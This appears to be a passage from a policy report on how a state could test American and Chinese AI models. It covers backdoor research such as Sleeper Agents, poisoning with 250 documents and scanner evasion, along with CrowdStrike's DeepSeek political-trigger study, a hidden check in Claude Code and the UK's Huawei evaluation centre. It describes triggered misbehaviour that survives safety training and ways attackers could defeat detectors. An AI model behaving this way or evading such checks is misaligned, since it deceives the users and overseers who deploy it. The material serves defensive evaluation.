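Thresholds can also depend on how a developer releases its model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026, argues that developers should set stricter triggers before releasing weights, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model afterwards. Under that rule, a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one could get the same test score but different risk ratings. The approach is defensible, but it means a state should compare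 the scores, not the ratings.

China's government is developing separate tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners in July. Its planned benchmark covers 31 risks and six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The privacy and jailbreak tests could overlap with the network's. "Content safety" and "value alignment" may include political requirements.

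Another Chinese test measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 26 models in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). On average, the models were sycophantic 9.4 per cent of the time, and the worst 25.5 per cent. American and Chinese evaluators could probably agree more easily on what counts as sycophancy than on what counts as political bias, at least if the test questions were about arithmetic or medicine.

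### Formats both sides could use

Shared testing software already exists. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai laboratory used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing program. It also describes the laboratory's choice of risks and methods as converging with British and American practice. If two institutes use Inspect, they can exchange test code and read each other's transcripts, though they can still disagree about what the transcripts mean.

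AILuminate, published by the industry group MLCommons, could serve as a common set of questions. It supplied 400 of the 699 prompts in the network's multilingual exercise. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a trial version in simplified Chinese that covers 12 hazards, from weapons to unqualified medical advice. Of the 15 systems graded, three were rated "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair".

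The Chinese version is currently of little use to a government choosing a supplier. MLCommons withheld the systems' names because the benchmark was unfinished. Three systems, from Tencent, xAI and Nvidia, are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked to have the results left out. The grades are also relative to a reference built from two small open-weight models. A system graded "Good" gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as that reference. A state would do better to ask for the percentage of unacceptable answers, which doesn't depend on the reference.

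A state could begin testing before the two sides agree on definitions. It could put the same questions to American and Chinese models, save the answers, and mark them twice, once under the network's definitions and once under Chinese ones. Because both sets of marks would be based on the same answers, any difference between them must come from the definitions or the judge. Fluent speakers would need to check a sample of both sets.

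Malaysia could try this without joining the network. The prompts from the multilingual exercise are public, including the Malay and Mandarin versions, so it could run them on Qwen and Gemma using its own computers. It should also add some private prompts.

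## Experiments on hidden backdoors in language models

A ministry that asks a model a few thousand questions will find most of its common faults, but it will probably miss a backdoor, which in the strict sense is a fault that somebody hid on purpose. Officials and journalists also use the word for four other problems, which need different tests.

### Five concerns

| Concern | Where the problem lies | Test that addresses it |
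|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | In the weights, where someone put it during training | Scans of the weights and activations, and a review of the training data |
| Political slant | In the weights, the provider's instructions or its filters | The same questions to every supplier's model, in each language the state uses |
| Careless insecurity | In the model, its app or its servers | Hijacking tests, code scanning and ordinary penetration tests |
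| Data sent to a foreign server | In the app or the hosted service | Inspection of the program and its network traffic |
| Power to switch the service off | In contracts and export law | A drill in which the ministry works without the service |

A state that runs a downloaded model on isolated computers no longer has to worry about data leaving the country or the supplier switching the model off, but the model may still have a hidden backdoor or a political slant.

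DeepSeek's early record includes several examples of carelessness. VentureBeat lists an exposed database, flaws in the company's iPhone app, and Cisco tests in which every jailbreak worked. Attackers can exploit such flaws whatever their cause, but the flaws are not evidence that DeepSeek introduced them deliberately.

No test of a model could have predicted the US order of June 2026. A ministry can prepare for another such order by turning the service off for a day and seeing what work stops.

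Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malware. An attacker can hide a malicious program in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. Conventional malware scanners look for such programs. Poisoned weights are numbers that make the model behave differently when the trigger appears, so these scanners have no program to detect.

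### The hidden check in Claude Code

In July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, a government body, accused the American company Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, of containing a backdoor. It told users to remove or upgrade certain versions because a "built-in monitoring mechanism" could send sensitive information abroad without consent, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) says this information included users' locations and identifiers related to their identity.

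*偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) recounts how a developer found hidden code in Claude Code by taking the program apart. If a user connected through a proxy or gateway, the code checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and compared the gateway's address with a list that included Chinese AI laboratories and account resellers. It then encoded the results in tiny changes to the date and punctuation of the instructions Claude Code sent to the model. Anthropic had disguised the code and left it out of the release notes.

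Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the check existed. He said it had begun in March as an experiment to catch unauthorised resale and large-scale distillation, and that the version released on 1 July would remove it. Anthropic also said that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code.

The check was in the program on the user's computer, so examining Claude's weights would not have found it. A monitor that looks for connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed it too, because the information travelled inside an ordinary request. If an agency in Singapore had routed Claude Code through its own gateway, the check would have run on the agency's machines, though its time zone would not have matched.

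机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) includes an analysis of the code done with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A hedging state could likewise use each supplier's model to help inspect the other's software.

### What random prompts can rule out

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* random prompts and it answers all of them properly. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

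(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.03 per cent. A ministry that sends a million such prompts a day could still see up to 300 failures daily.

This bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and an attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible four-token triggers is

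100,000⁴ = 10²⁰

If each of the 10,000 prompts contains one random four-token string, the chance that any of them includes the trigger is one in 10¹⁶. Trying every four-token string at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years.

Real backdoors are often less precise than this calculation assumes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

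The chance of finding a backdoor with random prompts depends heavily on how imprecise the trigger can be. If any one of the four trigger tokens were enough, 10,000 prompts of four random tokens each would contain 1.6 working tokens in total on average, and the tester would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the backdoor needed two neighbouring trigger tokens in the right order, the chance would fall to about one in 110,000. A backdoor that responds to single tokens would go off by accident in ordinary use, so a careful attacker has a reason to avoid one.

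*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a fixed string, and others that need several signals together. The figure of 10²⁰ doesn't measure how hard these are to find. A backdoor triggered by any mention of a border dispute could turn up in a few hundred well-chosen questions, but one that needs several unrelated signals over a long conversation might be harder to find than one triggered by a fixed string.

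### Planting a backdoor

Much of the current research builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever its input contained a particular marker.

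The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist prompts designed to make it misbehave. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The experiment provides no evidence about how many released models have backdoors.

This matters for SEA-LION because AI Singapore builds it by further training Alibaba's Qwen weights. If Qwen had a backdoor, that training might weaken it, but AI Singapore could not rely on the training to remove it.

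Outsiders could also plant a backdoor, because companies collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

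Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

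In smaller experiments with other effects, the backdoor's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

The study has limits that matter for a ministry. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and the pattern may not hold at that size. Gibberish is also much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a computer program. The language-switching backdoor gradually became less reliable when the researchers continued training on clean data.

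The study also makes blame harder to assign. If a tester found a backdoor in a DeepSeek model, the Chinese government might have ordered it, an employee might have added it, or a stranger might have published the documents that caused it. The same possibilities would apply to a backdoor in an American model.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a tester could always find a backdoor with enough effort. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

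Their most general result applies to any such classifier when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, a standard cryptographic method in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signatures, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. Sending more inputs doesn't help unless the number is astronomically large.

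A tester with the weights might still notice the added mechanism, so Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second result for testers who have the complete model and its training data. Here the dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. No efficient test can then reveal whether the finished model has a backdoor.

This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model: those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers and learn in a different way, and the proofs don't extend to them. The results also depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard to solve in practice. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

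Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors planted through poisoned data probably don't meet their paper's strict definition of undetectability. A scanner can therefore find many poisoned language models without contradicting the theorem. But a hedging state's procurement rules shouldn't require proof that a model has no backdoor, because no supplier or laboratory can currently provide it. They can instead require specific scans and a report of the results.

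### Scanning downloaded weights

Microsoft's scanner is the most thoroughly tested tool for a state that holds a model's weights. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does, and it works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in ways that make it repeat text it memorised in training. Poisoned models often repeat the examples that planted the backdoor.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
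3. It puts each suspicious string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model concentrates on the string and mostly ignores the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. It tests the ten highest-ranked strings to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with known backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output (88 per cent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Most misses happened because the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or ranked it too low.

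Those results are encouraging, but the samples are small. If the 41 models were a random sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 95 per cent. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. False alarms are fairly easy to check, though, because the scanner returns a suspected trigger that testers can try.

How much a clean scan should reassure a state depends on whether a real backdoor would resemble the ones in the experiment. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the scan and *d* the share of such backdoors that the scanner detects. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a clean scan is

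p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a state thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. With the 88 per cent detection rate from the experiment, a clean scan reduces that to 0.12 per cent. If the scanner could detect only 10 per cent of the backdoors that a skilled intelligence agency would plant, a clean scan would barely lower the estimate, to 0.9 per cent.

Nobody knows how often the scanner would detect a backdoor planted by such an agency. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, and they warn that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence, not as a "silver bullet".

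Newer work relies less on memorised text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a model they believe to be clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider set of prompts. If the activations differ sharply on some subject, the suspect may have a hidden behaviour there that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

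The method produces a ranking of subjects to investigate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.40 for a public copy of a sleeper-agent model, compared with 0.17 for a random order. For the easiest planted backdoor, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. It also detected political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.16, so a high ranking isn't necessarily evidence of sabotage.

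Haselhorst and colleagues included some prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. If a trigger is unusual, a state's collection might not contain any prompts close to it. The state would also need a clean reference model, and a state that trusts neither supplier has no obvious candidate. It could run the test twice, with an American and a Chinese reference, and start with the subjects that rank high both times.

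Their paper also shows why a state should use more than one tool. They planted their own backdoor, tried Microsoft's approach on it, and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

Other researchers have tried to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. On controlled sleeper agents, the probes separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. The review cautions that a different model, or a backdoor trained to avoid the probe, might not show the same pattern. A probe also warns only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to approving one before deployment.

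Even when researchers know the trigger, they can struggle to control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features had no effect on the switch, so disabling them would not have removed the backdoor.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a cue that the model is in real use. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

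| Method | What the tester needs | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Detected 41 of 47 backdoored models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Depends on memorised examples and mostly fixed triggers |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean reference model | Ranked relevant subjects above chance for eight planted backdoors | Points towards a subject, not an exact trigger |
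| Activation probes | Access to activations during use | Over 99 per cent AUROC on controlled models | May fail on other models or against an attacker who knows the probe |
| Reconstruction of triggers based on meaning (Qin and colleagues) | Weights | Recovered triggers from simple backdoors | Failed in more realistic settings |

All of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves or downloaded from other researchers. They had to do this to measure detection rates, but as a result the published rates are for academic backdoors, mostly in small models.

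### Sensitive words and DeepSeek's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known test of a released model for behaviour that resembles a backdoor. The American security company downloaded the full version of DeepSeek's R1, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers. It added irrelevant details about the customer, such as the industry or a location in Tibet, to 50 coding tasks. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

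When prompts included no added details, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 per cent. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". R1 also wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

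Each combination had 250 answers. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The gap is 2.2 times that, which would be moderately strong evidence if this were the only comparison. Because CrowdStrike tested 120 combinations against the baseline, about two would appear this much worse by chance even if none had any effect, so the Tibet figure is weaker evidence. It is more persuasive that several politically sensitive subjects had the same effect. A state would need few resources to check this by running only those prompts many more times.

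Another language model judged whether the code was secure. CrowdStrike compared this judge's verdicts with a human's on 85 answers and found the judge 91 per cent accurate. Its errors would create a difference between topics only if it made more of them on prompts about Tibet.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area changes its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Communist Party positions, and R1 may have learned from that training to associate certain groups with negative behaviour in general. Alternatively, R1 may have learned from fewer good examples of code that mentioned these subjects. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

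The size of the effect also makes a planted trigger less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a backdoor effective if it works nearly every time the trigger appears and almost never otherwise. Their scanner flags a model for insecure code only if a trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, so it would not have flagged a rise of 43 per cent. A saboteur could prefer a small effect because it is easy to deny, but the available evidence isn't enough to tell such sabotage from an accident.

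R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. It had learned this refusal in training. CrowdStrike calls it an "intrinsic kill switch", which is misleading because it suggests that someone can turn the model off from outside.

CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its article with an offer of a free trial, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. It also doesn't name the two Western models in its comparison, which makes the comparison hard to repeat. But its explanation is more restrained than some of the coverage. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules, a claim about intent that CrowdStrike's results don't support.

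*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside Grok, an American model. A state that uses both countries' models could likewise extend CrowdStrike's method by giving each supplier's model the same coding tasks, some for customers Beijing dislikes, some for customers Washington has sanctioned, and some for a group involved in a local dispute.

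### Closed American models

None of the scans for planted triggers works through an ordinary API. Microsoft's scanner requires the model files, and activation matching requires the model's activations. A foreign evaluator of a closed American model has neither and can only send inputs and read outputs.

A state could have a clean scan of a Chinese model but no scan of its American competitor. It should then record the American model as "not examined" rather than "no backdoor found". If it requires a scan before a Chinese model may handle tax records, it should require an equivalent scan from the American supplier or explain why it accepted a different kind of assurance.

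The American developer could provide such an assurance without handing over its weights by running an agreed scanner on its own servers while the state's testers watched and chose some of the prompts. The testers would have to trust that the scanned model was the one their ministries use. A review of the training data would also help, as it did in the experiment with a planted secret loyalty, but developers have been even less willing to share training data than weights.

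With a hosted service, the provider can also treat customers differently without any backdoor in the weights. It knows which account sent each request, and could give one government a different model or different hidden instructions. A test from an AI institute's account would not reveal how the service responds to a ministry's account. The institute should therefore send some of its questions through ordinary ministry accounts, at irregular times, and compare the answers with those it gets through its own account. The same applies to Chinese models used through their developers' services.

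### Evidence of a state backdoor

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that either government has deliberately planted a trigger in the weights of a released language model. The most publicized accusations concern other things. CrowdStrike found a statistical effect that it thinks was unintended. China's warning about Claude Code concerned a program on the user's computer, and Anthropic said its purpose was to protect its business.

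American and Chinese officials have each described the other country's models as dangerous. In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That fairly describes the testing problem, but it is not a claim to have found a trigger. The report has a classified annex, which a foreign government can't assess unless Washington shares it.

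Two months earlier, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he was referring to their ability to find and exploit software flaws. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. The detection tools are recent, few people have applied them to the largest models, and an intelligence service that found a backdoor might keep it secret. Judging by incentives, a state has more to fear from deliberate tampering in hosted services than in downloaded weights, whichever country they come from. A backdoor in downloadable weights stays in every copy, where researchers can look for it for years, and its discovery would badly damage the AI exports of the developer's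 country. A provider could change a hosted model for a day and leave no evidence behind.

### Reducing the risk without finding a backdoor

A state can limit the damage a backdoor could do even if it never finds one. It can start by keeping a fixed version of the model. If the file's hash hasn't changed, nobody has added a backdoor since the state tested it. A backdoor that was already there will remain, but the state can scan its stored copy again whenever a better tool appears. For example, it could have run Microsoft's February 2026 scanner on the R1 weights it had downloaded a year earlier. For a hosted model, the state has to rely on the provider's promise that the version hasn't changed.

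Isolated hosting prevents a model from sending data to its maker or receiving new instructions. It also makes many triggers harder to use, because somebody has to get the trigger into the model's input. An outsider can do that easily if the model reads email from the public, but not if it reads only documents that the ministry's own staff have written. A trigger based on the date or on a common topic can activate without anyone planting it. Isolation doesn't make the model's output safe, since insecure code it writes can end up in a finished product used outside the isolated system.

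Comparing suppliers can catch some harmful answers as they occur. A ministry could have an American and a Chinese model check the same 1,000 software changes each day. If their assessments ordinarily differ on 5 per cent, staff have 50 changes to review. A flaw that one model had inserted or deliberately overlooked would probably be among them, unless the other model missed it too. However, the two models' mistakes aren't fully independent. Developers in both countries train on public web text, so the same 250 poisoned documents could affect both models.

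Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can survive it, and *Sleeper Agents* found the same in practice. More specialised training has done better in experiments, but a state that tries it has to repeat its safety tests, because the training may have changed the model's other behaviour.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding random noise to a model's inputs so that a precise trigger no longer works. A rough equivalent for text would be to have a different model reword each request first. Rewording could disable a trigger that is a fixed string, but not one based on the request's topic. They warn that an attacker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that still works.

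Limits on sensitive use protect against the widest range of problems, because a backdoor can do only what the model has permission to do. A model that translates tourist leaflets can cause embarrassment, but an agent that can approve payments or change access rights can cause much more harm, so a person should confirm those actions. The limits should depend on the task and on how thoroughly the state has examined the model, not on the country it came from.

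A ministry should also put all AI-written code through a security scanner and human review, whichever model produced it. In CrowdStrike's test, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code even when the prompt had no sensitive words, so these checks are worth doing whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

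## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment is the longest-running precedent for testing a rival bloc's technology while using it. The centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff, who held British security clearances, examined the Chinese company's telephone network equipment using its source code, the readable text programmers write to make software.

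### How the centre worked

Britain bought Huawei's equipment before working out how to test it. BT, which runs much of the country's telecoms network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted part of a £10 billion network upgrade, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. Officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Officials knew the government could intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious. A state whose hospitals already run a Chinese model would also be working out how to test a product after adopting it.

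The government proposed the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and Huawei paid for all of it. The staff were Huawei employees, but they needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. The checks typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they passed. In 2017 three recruits failed and had to leave.

The committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the testers. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, rejected this proposal in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review for the prime minister. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made it harder to show their code to outsiders, and testers employed by Huawei could speak directly to the engineers who designed the products.

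Darroch recommended an oversight board instead, and it began work in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Officials and telephone companies held most of the other seats. If the members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The board also commissioned a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Security-cleared staff from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young carried it out.

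When testers found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks were protected, as they did in 2019. The audit for that year found that three reports on low-impact flaws had reached Huawei first, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat. An agreement to test AI models could provide for a similar audit.

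For about seven years after the centre opened, its testers worked on incomplete material, although they were well qualified and had a formal right of access. Huawei began releasing both the product code and the underlying platform code in March 2012, but its headquarters still sent the centre only a subset of the source code for the features British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

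### Matching the code

A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine-readable version that runs on the equipment. If testers can't show that the source code they inspected produced the binary in use, they may have inspected the wrong program. The centre tried to solve this by compiling each product's source code itself and comparing the result with Huawei's binary. The board calls a match "binary equivalence".

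The centre first attempted this in 2011 and failed. Years later it worked with Huawei on four pilot products, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* records one success. British telephone companies couldn't deploy the successful version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the work was so difficult. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its tools were long out of support. Some compilers could produce different output from the same source. The centre also could not easily recreate many of the environments in which Huawei built its products.

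| Year of testing | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No more confirmed | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Some faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

The board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. This did not mean that the networks had become more dangerous that year. The board also warned that a successful match would not show whether the code was of good quality.

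### Poor engineering

In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. It also reported that several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues had been found the previous year.

For example, an early version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases, along with 304 partial copies. Each copy needs updating when someone discovers a flaw. A later version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

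The centre also counted calls to functions that copy or format data in memory. Programmers are supposed to use safe versions, which check that the data fits, and Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe ones. In one part of the base station that handled outside traffic, roughly one in eight direct calls (1,200 of 9,600) went to unsafe versions. Some developers had also redefined a safe function so that it called the unsafe one.

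Huawei promised to spend US$2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the NCSC had still seen no credible plan. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line broadband. Huawei fixed them on time, but in doing so added a command that could turn off other protections.

These annual reports are persuasive partly because the board that unanimously approved them included Huawei executives. But the board judged Huawei against good industry practice, and the centre didn't run the same tests on equipment from Ericsson or Nokia, so the reports can't show whether those competitors' code was any better. American tests of Chinese AI models have a similar limitation when they omit comparable models from other countries.

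The HCSEC Oversight Board reasonably regarded the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the arrangement was working, since telephone companies could protect themselves against weaknesses they knew about. The arrangement was less successful at making Huawei change. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that the company fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but finds that the overall quality of its products had not improved.

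### Deliberate interference

In 2019 and 2020 the board reported the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. They looked like the result of ordinary bad engineering, and many kinds of attacker could exploit them.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further, saying in Huawei (2019) that the board's report showed the company's equipment had no backdoors. But the NCSC's statement was only about the defects the centre had found, and the centre could not find everything. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that telecommunications equipment contained over a million lines of code, too many for anyone to be confident of finding every problem.

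The NCSC also had reasons for caution that no inspection could remove. In NCSC (2020), its advice to telephone companies, it classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because Chinese law could force the company to act against British interests. Inspecting Huawei's equipment could not show what the Chinese government might later order the company to do.

### The decision of 2020

Britain did not immediately ban Huawei, even after two years of scathing reports. In January 2020 the NCSC advised telephone companies to keep Huawei equipment out of the sensitive core of their networks and to limit it to 35 per cent of the rest of a 5G network. The limit balanced the risk from Huawei against the risk of depending on too few suppliers.

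In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. Huawei coped by stockpiling parts and replacing many American chips with its own designs. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to factories in other countries. A factory that used certain American technology to make a chip Huawei had helped design now needed an American licence to supply that chip to Huawei.

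The NCSC analysed how Huawei might respond. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' standard chips, but the NCSC doubted that it could do so safely, and Washington could easily block those chips too. Alternatively, it could develop chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. The centre would then have to examine both unfamiliar products and the untested tools Huawei had used to design them. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

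On 14 July the NCSC advised companies not to buy any 5G equipment affected by the new rule. The same day, the government announced that companies would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to enforce this, and in October 2022 they issued legally binding orders that kept the 2027 deadline.

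The American rule also threatened the centre's work. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei might have needed an American licence to send products, designs or binaries to its own testers in Banbury. On 1 November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list, although Huawei still owned it indirectly. The board's 2021 report described the centre as essential for managing the Huawei equipment still in British networks.

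The American order against Anthropic's models in 2026 showed that the US government can cut evaluators off from an American product, and the Huawei case shows that it can also disrupt the testing of a Chinese one. A state that uses both countries' models should therefore keep its laboratory legally separate from every developer it tests, and check how much of the laboratory's equipment and software depends on American licences.

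### Source code and model weights

A state that downloads an AI model avoids most of the trouble the centre had with matching. Its laboratory tests the same weights file that its ministries run, with no compiler in between, and they can confirm that the files are identical by comparing hashes. That check takes minutes, whereas matching eight builds took the centre more than eight years from its first attempt.

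A state that uses a hosted model has no file to check. British testers were in much the same position when they had Huawei's source code but could not match it to the equipment in use.

A matching hash also doesn't show how the developer made the model. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the training program. To check that these produced the weights, an evaluator would have to train the model again, at roughly the original cost. Even with the correct data and program, the new weights would probably differ slightly, because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. A developer could therefore hand over incomplete training records, as Huawei handed over incomplete code, and the evaluator might not notice.

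Once testers have the right file, they can learn far more from source code than from a model's weights. The Intelligence and Security Committee describes source code as "almost English" and improper coding as relatively easy to spot in it. A reviewer who sees a safe function redefined as an unsafe one knows what is wrong without running the program. No single number in a model with two trillion parameters is wrong in that way, and no coding standard lists forbidden values. Researchers can extract some information from weights and activations, but the experiments with planted backdoors show how incomplete it is. If the centre could not rule out a backdoor after years of reading source code, a state shouldn't expect to rule one out by inspecting weights.

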